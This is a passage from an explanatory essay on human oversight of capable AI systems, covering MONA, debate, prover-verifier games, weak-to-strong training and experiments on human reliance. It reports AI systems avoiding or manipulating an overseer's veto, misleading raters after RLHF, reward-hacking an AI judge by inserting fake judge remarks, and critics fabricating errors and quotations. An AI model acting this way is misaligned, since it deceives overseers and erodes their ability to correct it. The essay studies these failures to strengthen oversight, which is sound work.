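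Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained with MONA would find it difficult or impossible to learn move 37, because people did not foresee the move's value. The system could still surpass its overseers by finding good steps that they recognise but had not thought of. But MONA largely avoids the interface problem by giving up the proposals that cause it. That may be worthwhile for the mosquitoes, where the harm from a bad surprise could be much greater than the benefit of a good one, but it would be a waste in Go.

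MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step, so developers have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge. If a planner delivers forty pages as a single step, MONA offers no more protection than the overseer's opinion of the whole document.

### Why a system might avoid the veto

So far, the system has left the manager's veto alone. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, explains why a capable system with a fixed goal might not. Suppose the reservoir system's only goal is to provide electricity and irrigation, and it expects to achieve 100 units by keeping the water high. If there is a 10% chance that the manager will overrule it and leave it with 40, its expected result is

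0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 94.

Removing that chance is therefore worth up to 6 units to the system, even if it doesn't dislike the manager or want to survive for its own sake. Clark's argument applies to almost any goal that an override would set back, if the system sees no value in being corrected.

Giving the system a kinder goal solves only part of the problem. A system that cares about human welfare has a reason not to harm people, but it can make a veto less likely without harming anyone. It might make itself indispensable or present its plans so reassuringly that nobody refuses them, leaving the manager with a veto she never uses. Clark also points out that overseers are few compared with everyone whose welfare counts. If the system gives equal weight to the welfare of 10,000 people, the manager's welfare is one ten-thousandth of the total, so almost any benefit to the valley could outweigh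 what she loses when the system manipulates her.

Anthropic's experiment suggests that a system could easily get a harmful request past human reviewers by first asking for 50 harmless approvals, by which time the catch rate has fallen from 17% to 5%. The system would not need to plan this. If training rewarded it for finishing jobs, it could learn whichever pattern of requests gets approved.

The incentive changes if the system is unsure whether its plan is what people want, because a veto then gives it information about that. Suppose a plan has an 80% chance of being worth 100 to people and a 20% chance of being worth −100. Carrying it out without asking is worth 60 on average. If the manager would veto the plan only when it is bad, and always then, asking her first raises the average to 80 by avoiding the loss. A system designed to do what people want should therefore ask first.

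But the calculation depends on how good she is at refusing. Suppose she catches only 13.6% of bad plans, like the testers, and refuses 3% of good ones. Asking her is then worth

0.8 × 0.97 × 100 − 0.2 × 0.864 × 100 = 60.3,

which is hardly better than not asking. If she catches only 5%, it is worth 58.6, and even a well-meaning system would do better to go ahead without her. Clark notes that the case for deferring to people assumes that they are reasonably rational. Inattentive approval therefore lets bad plans through and also weakens a system's reason to ask at all.

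Clark concedes that nobody knows how common fixed goals are in real AI systems, and that the argument shows the direction of the incentive but not its strength. Drexler accepts that a system persistently pursuing an unlimited goal would tend to gather resources and protect itself. He thinks developers can avoid building such systems, because finishing a particular job on time and within budget is a limited goal. The disagreement is largely about whether very capable planners will have lasting goals that nobody gave them, and experiments on small grids can't settle that.

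Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under their model, a system trained with MONA gains nothing from influencing later steps, so it has no reason to act early to prevent a later veto. It still gains from influencing the overseer's approval of the current step, for example by making a bad step look promising.

### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate, the overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. They must also be able to ignore or reverse the output and halt the system safely, for instance with a stop button. Under Article 26, organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people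 with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Digital Omnibus delayed these duties too. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of how people use them, such as in hiring or critical infrastructure. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Unlike Article 86, Article 14 has no exception for safety components in water and electricity supply, so the reservoir system could fall under Article 14.

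These requirements cover much of what Passi and Singh ask for, but most of them concern what overseers are able to do. Anthropic's testers were able to read, understand and refuse the dangerous command, yet 86% of them approved it. Overseers who rarely do the work themselves may also lose the skill to judge it.

Since Article 14 requires effective oversight, regulators could ask for evidence that the oversight works. Airports already test security staff by adding images of weapons to X-rays of harmless bags. The reservoir's engineers could similarly slip in an occasional schedule that would flood the campsite, block the gates from following it, and record how often the manager sends such schedules back. This test can include only dangers the engineers already know about, but a manager who misses those is unlikely to catch others.

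## Can other AI systems help people inspect a proposal?

The reservoir manager could use a second AI system to look for dangers in the schedule the first one proposed. Its criticisms may be much easier to judge than the schedule itself. If one criticism is that families will be camping on the flood plain in April, she can check by telephoning the campsite, without having to follow the search that produced the schedule.

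Researchers hope that helpers can do this for almost any dispute by narrowing it to a question that a person can answer. This is part of the wider problem of supervising a system that is more capable than its supervisor, which researchers call *scalable oversight*.

### How a debate narrows a dispute

The best-known method is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which of them gave the most useful true information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

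"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which a human judge asks two AI systems, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge could have felt sure after any of these statements and been wrong, so the debate should continue until neither side can add anything that would change the judge's mind. Alice and Bob don't discuss other considerations, such as the beaches, because a good debater sticks to the one line of argument that decides the question.

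The method can also settle questions that are too big for the judge. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. Bob can count them, though the judge can't. Alice has to split her total between the numbers below 500,000 and the rest. If she gives the correct figure of 41,538 for the lower half, she must claim 36,962 for the upper half, which is two too many. Bob says the upper half is wrong, Alice splits that count in turn, and so on. After about 20 splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

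Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can do only quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical amount of time. But real debates depend on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that only experiments can show where it holds. In their small experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels.

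Debate was intended mainly for training AI systems, which would answer without a debate once people were using them. A manager could also watch a debate before making a decision, and most experiments with people have tested that use.

### Do debates help human judges?

Early results looked very good. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), two language models argued over a question about a story that the judge could not read. The debaters could quote the story, and software verified their quotations. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% with neither the story nor a debate. AI judges reached 76%, compared with 48%.

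These judges lacked information, though, which the debaters could supply by quoting. A person facing a superhuman plan may have all the information and still be unable to reason through it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate with AI judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding. It compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer, and with letting the judge answer alone. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat answering alone.

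Consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, is an important comparison because it resembles how people now ask chatbots for advice. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested both debate and consultancy on claims about COVID-19. Debate made people more accurate, but consultancy lowered their accuracy slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time. In the 140 sessions where the judge started out right and the consultant argued for the wrong answer, only 49.3% of judges were still right at the end.

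In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. They recruited 507 people for five experiments and arranged for about half to start with a mistaken general belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued opposite sides, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change.

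That supports debate, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. The people who saw debates also started with lower accuracy than those who saw a consultant, so they had more room to improve. Combining several people's verdicts in a vote weighted by confidence produced a larger gain, from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate did not increase the gain. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, though they gave only about a quarter of the verdicts.

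People also respond to how a debater argues. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, generated 68 debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of them, they rewrote one side's arguments to include jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing that might influence how readers judged the rest. Across 369 judges, these tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether its suspect was guilty or innocent. The study was too small to show which tricks worked. It also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of average rhetoric. But training a system to win debates would also select for tricks that work.

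### When approval is the reward

Much of the training behind today's chatbots already rewards approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people limited time to judge a model's answers from before and after such training. The training did not make the model better at the tasks, but it raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted as right by 24.1 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18.3 points on programming problems.

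The researchers also trained a model by rewarding it only for correct answers. It became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, its explanations were often unconvincing, and people chose "unsure". So people can fail to recognise right answers from a model trained for correctness, as well as being misled by wrong answers from one trained for approval.

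Using an AI judge does not remove the problem. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition mathematics, with a weaker AI model judging whether each solution was correct. After a while, the model's accuracy fell while the judge's approval kept rising. The model had learned to insert remarks that appeared to come from the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* (2026) reports another experiment in which, late in training, an AI judge accepted 97% of the wrong answers that were unfinished.

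Kenton and colleagues then added a critic. The same model played both roles, earning a reward as solver when the judge accepted a solution and as critic when the judge rejected it. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 45%

of the gap. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak instead of collapsing. Outside mathematics, developers often have no answer key to tell them when to stop training, so a method that doesn't depend on stopping at the right moment is valuable.

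However, in early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, so the researchers restricted it to between 50 and 150 words. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Wells and colleagues (2026) report similar behaviour in *Research update: RL on debate games*, where the critic learned to agree with a solution at first and then condemn it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the solutions kept improving.

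Debate training can therefore improve proposals without producing a trustworthy critic. That may be enough for a developer who wants a better planner, but not for the reservoir manager, who wants to read the criticism. Kenton and colleagues also tried rewarding the critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, whatever that verdict was. The critic improved only slowly, although in a separate test the same model learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones quite well.

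### A mistake that nobody can find

In the debate about primes, Bob could win because he knew which half of the range contained the mistake. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tested debate with human debaters and found that this approach often fails, because a dishonest debater could build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this an obfuscated argument. According to the summary in BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*, they had no fix for it.

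Take a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that the number is not prime without revealing its factors. Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 100 ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob has run the test, so he knows that one of her 100 claims is false, but he can't tell which. If he has to attack one, he will pick a true claim 99 times in 100 and lose. (If the judge understood the quick test, Bob could just show her the result, so suppose she doesn't.)

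Questioning Alice doesn't help, because she doesn't know where the factor is either. The judge also can't reject every argument of this form, because the same 100 claims would all be true if the number were prime.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) has Bob, the "estimator", estimate the probability that each claim is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice, the "prover", then picks the claim where she thinks his estimate is most wrong, and the debate continues with that claim. Bob can answer 99% for all 100 ranges. These estimates imply that one claim is false on average, which is enough to undermine the conclusion. To beat him, Alice would have to find a range for which 99% is clearly wrong, and she can't do that without knowing where the factor is.

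If Bob can't distinguish a true argument with 100 fragile steps from a false one, he will give both the same estimates. The method's guarantee therefore covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions still hold if the probabilities of their steps change slightly. To prove a claim, an honest system has to find a stable argument for it, and there may not be one.

The estimates could still be useful to the health minister. Suppose the mosquito plan depends on 100 independent assumptions about the river basin, and a critic can't fault any of them but gives each a 99% chance of holding. The chance that they all hold is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. She would learn that the plan is fragile, even though nobody could say which assumption would fail.

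So far the method exists mainly as theory. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to act as both prover and estimator on questions about long texts. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover's behaviour hardly changed. The prover's smaller claims often had little to do with the larger ones they were supposed to support. Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory do not automatically become something models can learn, and that scale alone does not explain the failure. But their largest model had only eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and training it for 120 rounds took four days. They never got as far as testing an obfuscated argument. Their results show that the method is hard to train with little compute, but are much weaker evidence about what a leading laboratory could do with it.

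### Solutions written to be checked

Another approach is to train a system to write solutions that are easy to check. Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, first trained a model on school mathematics only to get the right answer. Its solutions became harder to follow, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes when checking them. This resembles the problem Wen and colleagues saw with their perfect reward.

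Their remedy is a game with three roles. A small model, the verifier, reads a solution and estimates the probability that it is correct. A larger model plays both the "helpful prover", which should write correct solutions, and the "sneaky prover", which should write wrong solutions that look correct.

In each round, the researchers first train the verifier on solutions from both provers, using the known answers, and then train the provers against the improved verifier. A solution that fits the prover's role always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't, and among those that fit, more convincing solutions get higher rewards. Making a wrong answer persuasive therefore doesn't increase the helpful prover's reward. The sneaky prover keeps finding the verifier's weak spots, which the next round of training can correct.

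As training went on, people with limited time became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions, even though only the small verifier had checked solutions in the game. They also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, so the training that makes an honest system clearer also produces a more skilful deceiver. The game also requires problems with known answers, which the minister does not have.

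A model trained to be both correct and easy to check gained only about half as much accuracy as one trained for correctness alone. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax, and it gives developers a reason not to train for clarity. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tests a way to avoid this loss by using two models. One solves the problem and stays fixed, while the other, the "translator", learns to rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to verify. This improved legibility without lowering accuracy, but the evidence on legibility is qualitative, and the method has not yet been tested with people.

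In mathematics, a rewritten solution hardly needs to follow the solver's original route, because correct steps prove the answer either way. For the reservoir, the explanation needs to show how the search reached its result, and a tidy argument for high water may not do that. The game rewards faithful translations, but the manager's engineers would still have to test them by changing a premise and running the search again.

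### Learning from a weaker teacher

Weak-to-strong generalisation does not involve inspection. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues had a weak model label a set of examples, some of them incorrectly, and then trained a stronger model on those labels to see whether it would copy the mistakes or do better. The weak model stood in for people who will one day have to train systems more capable than themselves.

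They measured how much of the gap the student closed:

(student's accuracy − teacher's) / (strong model's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's).

For example, if the teacher gets 60%, the student 81%, and the same strong model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has closed 21 of the 30 percentage points, or 70% of the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 after learning from a model about as capable as GPT-2, with a training method that reinforced the student's own confident answers. GPT-4 did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Burns and colleagues suggest that the successes occur because the strong model has already learned a great deal about the task, so the labels only have to draw out what it has learned.

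In weak-to-strong training, a teacher supplies labels but never examines the student's proposals, so she doesn't learn their weak points or why they might work. Burns and colleagues call their approach complementary to scalable oversight, in which the weaker supervisor interacts with the strong model to supervise it better. If weak-to-strong training succeeded at the reservoir, the manager would receive better schedules on average but would be no better at recognising a bad one.

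Success also depends on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. If she mislabels one example in ten at random, the student may find that the truth fits the labels better than any other simple rule. But if she always mislabels the same kind of case, her mistake becomes part of the pattern the student learns. For instance, experts who all overlooked the campsite would teach the system to overlook it too.

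Theoretical work reaches similar conclusions. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that the weak model's accuracy and calibration limit how well the strong model can perform, and that too much training makes the strong model fit the weak model's errors. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that one common method, training briefly on the weak model's labels, can fail to reach the right answer even with unlimited data.

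### Who checks the critic?

All of these methods except the last give the manager another system to trust. If she can't judge the planner, it isn't obvious why she should believe the critic, or a third system that checks the critic.

Having an AI judge give the final verdict doesn't solve this problem. When Carro and colleagues repeated their experiment with AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the other models' accuracy didn't change significantly.

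*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) lists four conditions that must hold before debate could justify trusting an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent must be good at debate, and that skill must imply that it is mostly honest. It must stay about as honest once it is in use, and its work must tolerate some errors. The experiments so far mostly concern the first two conditions, and the bluffing critics are evidence against the second.

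Supporters of debate reply that the manager need not trust either side, because their incentives are opposed and each gains by exposing the other. Kenton and colleagues ran a mild test of this by instructing the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. The solver also recovered without a critic, so much of the recovery came from the reward for convincing the judge, but the judge stayed reliable for longer with a critic present. When they weakened the judge and told both sides to mislead, the solver still learned to solve the problems, but the critic kept fabricating errors and the judge kept believing them. A system that acquired its aims in training might be harder to correct than one following an instruction.

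Opposed incentives also make the critic's objections less informative. Suppose 10 plans in 100 are bad, and the critic objects to 9 of those but also to 72 of the 90 good ones. Of the 81 plans it objects to, 9 are bad, so an objection raises the chance that a plan is bad only from 10% to 11%. The manager learns almost nothing from the fact that the critic objected, and can learn more only if the objection contains something she can check.

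A second reply is that separately trained helpers will make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If they all make the same errors, it is still wrong 10% of the time. AI judges seem to be closer to the second case. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three small models was right 89.61% of the time, and the best single judge 89.55%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at cases in which a specialised AI judge was confidently wrong. In 82 of 83, the middle verdict of three general language models was the same wrong answer. ("Wrong" here means that it differed from the benchmark's label, and where every judge disagrees with a label, the label may be at fault.)

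Using a diverse panel of AI judges sometimes helps. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate. Panels that combined models from several companies and gave them different personas improved from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels of seven copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. But a separately trained critic has to improve along with the system it criticises. In preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, using a critic that did not train alongside the system was no better than using none.

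The best approach is to give the helper a narrow job whose results people can check without trusting it. A critic of a computer program can supply an input on which the program fails, and the programmer can run it. A proof checker is the extreme case, because it only tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from fixed rules. In the reservoir example, the critic's motives hardly matter if it supplies the campsite's telephone number, because people can call and check for themselves.

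Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, provide some evidence that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checks the critic's claims. They tested five pairs of stronger debaters and weaker AI judges on code and logic puzzles. In the three pairs that met both conditions, debate cut the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage and the judge tended to summarise its claims instead of testing them. A single critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as the researchers acknowledge, but both conditions are easy to test before anyone relies on a critic.

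A narrow critic can report only flaws for which it can produce evidence, so a plan it does not flag may still be bad. Suppose again that 10 plans in 100 are bad, and that the critic exposes 8 of them with evidence that holds up and raises no false alarms. Of the 92 remaining plans, 2 are bad, so each has a 97.8% chance of being good. That is much better than 90%, but just short of the 98% the manager would need if a bad plan did fifty times as much harm as a good plan did good. Her engineers could estimate the critic's success rate by planting flaws, just as they might test her own attention, but the critic may miss unfamiliar flaws more often than planted ones.

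Even then, a person has to answer the last question correctly. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* points out that sampling many human answers can remove random mistakes but not systematic ones. If the campsite's owner tells every caller that the field never floods because it hasn't flooded in his nine years of owning it, a perfect debate will still lead the manager to the wrong water level.

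## Do people rely on AI more wisely when they can inspect it?

A clear table of assumptions or an honest critic should help the reservoir manager accept good recommendations and refuse bad ones. Hundreds of experiments offer evidence on whether such help works. In most of them, people see an AI system's advice, sometimes with an explanation, and then make the decision themselves. On average, they do better than people working alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. Explanations often make people accept more of the advice, whether it is right or wrong. The main exceptions are explanations that make the answer easy to check.

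### How to measure reliance

Experimenters usually know the right answers, so they can count how often people accept correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance. Experimenters can also test whether the person and machine together do better than either one alone, which researchers call complementary performance or synergy. This is much harder than doing better than the person alone, which people can achieve just by copying a machine that is better than they are.

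Suppose an AI system makes 100 proposals to a group of engineers, and 70 of them are right. The engineers judge them first without explanations and then, in a parallel test, with them:

| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right proposals accepted, out of 70 | 56 | 63 |
| Wrong proposals refused, out of 30 | 15 | 9 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 71 | 72 |

Accuracy has risen by one point, so a study that reported only accuracy would find a slight improvement. But the engineers now accept 21 wrong proposals instead of 15. Without explanations, they accepted 80% of right proposals and 50% of wrong ones, a gap of 30 percentage points. With explanations, they accept 90% and 70%, a gap of 20 points, so they accept more proposals overall but are worse at telling right ones from wrong ones.

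The effect of the explanations on accuracy depends on how often the system is right. If the acceptance rates stay the same but the system is right 90 times in 100, the explanations raise the number of correct decisions from 77 to 84, though accepting everything would give 90. If the system is right only 50 times in 100, they lower the number from 65 to 60.

A person can also rely on a machine sensibly and still get a bad result. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) therefore distinguishes "outcome-graded" reliance, scored by whether the advice turned out to be right, from "strategy-graded" reliance, which means accepting advice when the machine is likely to do better than the person. If the person is right 60% of the time and the machine 99.999%, deferring to the machine is a good strategy even on the rare occasion when it fails. Fok and Weld prefer the strategy-graded standard.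 It requires a good estimate of how reliable the machine is, as does the rule that compares a proposal's chance of being right with the stakes. Experimenters more often use the outcome-graded standard, which they can score from an answer key.

### What hundreds of experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reported effects as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, a medium to large effect), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

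Which of the two was better made a large difference. When people were better than the machine, the combination beat both (0.46). When the machine was better, the combination did worse than the machine (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same set-up for several tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
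| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who are good at a task may also be good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, that is discouraging for superhuman systems, where the machine is better than the person from the start. Showing people an explanation or the machine's confidence made no significant difference to the averages.

Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In October, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, published a new analysis limited to generative AI. AI agents did most of the searching and data extraction. The analysis covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. The pattern was similar, with people using AI doing better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself.

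This time, people gained more over working alone when the AI explained itself. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. The same result could also arise if explanations only made people accept more advice from an AI that was better than they were, as in the invented example. They report no similar link between explanations and outperforming the better of the person or the AI working alone. Giving people and AI different parts of the work was associated with improvement on both measures.

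### Persuasive explanations

In many early studies, the AI was far more accurate than the people, so the people could add little. Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested explanations more fairly by choosing tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. People judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from the American law school admission test. About 100 people took part in each version of each task. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the answer.

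On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. When people saw only the AI's answer and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, better than either alone. Adding an explanation of the AI's answer gave 88%, which was not a significant change, and explanations brought no significant gain on the other two tasks either. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, the overall result combined two opposite effects, because explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes themselves.

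Better explanations did not solve the problem. For the reviews, Bansal and colleagues also tried explanations written by a human expert. More people found these useful (53%, compared with 38% for the AI's own explanations of beer reviews), but they did not make significantly better decisions. The researchers also showed arguments for the two likeliest answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often, which helps only if they can find the right answer themselves, and their accuracy did not improve significantly.

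### When checking is cheap

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's advice. Most explanations fail, in their view, because they instead describe how the machine reached its answer, for example by listing the facts that carried the most weight in a prediction that someone will reoffend. A reader can find the list plausible and still not know whether the prediction is right.

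Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the AI's explanation let people verify its answer. In all five where it did, the person and AI together outperformed either alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did just as well when shown the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were known.

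In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) showed people a maze with four exits, only one of which they could reach from the start. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. For some participants, it also highlighted its path to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

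In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance on small or medium mazes but reduced it on large ones, which were 50 squares by 50. The reduction was 1.74 (95% interval 0.89 to 2.76) on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, where zero means no effect. Solving a small maze takes hardly more effort than checking a path through it, but solving a large one takes much more.

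The form of the explanation mattered too. When the AI gave the same path as written directions ("left, up, right"), people relied on wrong advice about as much as they did with no explanation. The directions contained all the information people needed but were tedious to follow. By contrast, 15 people saw a path that turned blue where it went through a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong answer.

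Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In another study, they paid participants either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze, and participants overrelied on the AI less at the higher rate. If an AI is wrong one time in five, checking its answer is worth at most 10 cents on average for a 50-cent maze but only 0.2 cents for a 1-cent maze, so skipping the check on a 1-cent maze can be reasonable.

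An easy check has to test the actual claim, though. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that claims to have found the nearest of three exits from a maze. A highlighted path to that exit proves that it can be reached, but not that the other two are further away. They expect such an explanation to help very little unless it also shows the shortest paths to the other exits. Similarly, adding up the length of one delivery round did not show that it was the shortest.

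Fok and Weld add that an explanation of a single decision does not have to give the machine's real reasons, as long as it lets the person check the answer. That seems right for mazes and is right for rewritten proofs, but many of the manager's decisions cannot be checked this way.

### Newer experiments with language models

Language models explain their answers fluently even when the answers are wrong. Two recent experiments tested how this affects people. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 people answered factual yes-or-no questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They saw answers prepared with GPT-4o, half of them wrong, with or without an explanation and links to sources. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose very hard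 questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam so that participants, who had finished high school, could not easily solve them. Participants saw answers from DeepSeek R1, again half of them wrong, and judged whether each was right. Each group had 25 people.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) | | | |
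| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |
| Palod and colleagues (2026) | | | |
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| With an argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| With arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| With the model's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
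| With a summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |

In the 2025 experiment, explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered it for wrong ones, even though people clicked on a source only about a quarter of the time. Some of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. This fits Fok and Weld's idea, because people can check a claim like the one about Brazil by comparing the two numbers.

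Explanations also made people less likely to ask follow-up questions. When the answer was wrong and came without sources, 65.3% of people who saw only the answer wrote a follow-up question, compared with 27.6% of those who also saw an explanation. That is a bad sign for inspection, which depends on people asking questions.

Palod and colleagues conclude that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong, and that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. But in their experiment, people who saw the trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones, which suggests that traces helped too. The experiment is too small to rank the displays, though. Each group judged only about 100 right and 100 wrong answers, so a difference of 14 percentage points between two groups could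 easily be due to chance.

It does add to the evidence that people are poor judges of what helps them. Participants rated the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time and the trace only 56.5%, although the argument came from a different model that was told to defend the answer. When participants found a trace helpful, they judged the answer correct 86.7% of the time, but only 55.8% of those judgements were right.

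Both experiments used models well behind the current ones, and human studies will probably always lag like this. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to notice.

### What long use does to overseers

Most of these experiments last less than an hour, while an overseer may do the job for years. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on a 1983 paper in which Lisanne Bainbridge observed that operators get less practice as machines do more, yet have to take over when something unusual goes wrong and they need their skills most. Overseeing AI agents adds a stream of plans and approval requests that arrives faster than anyone can read it, so people start to judge by fluency and habit.

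Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make this worse. If developers reward a system for a tired overseer's approval, it learns to write confident summaries that get even less scrutiny.

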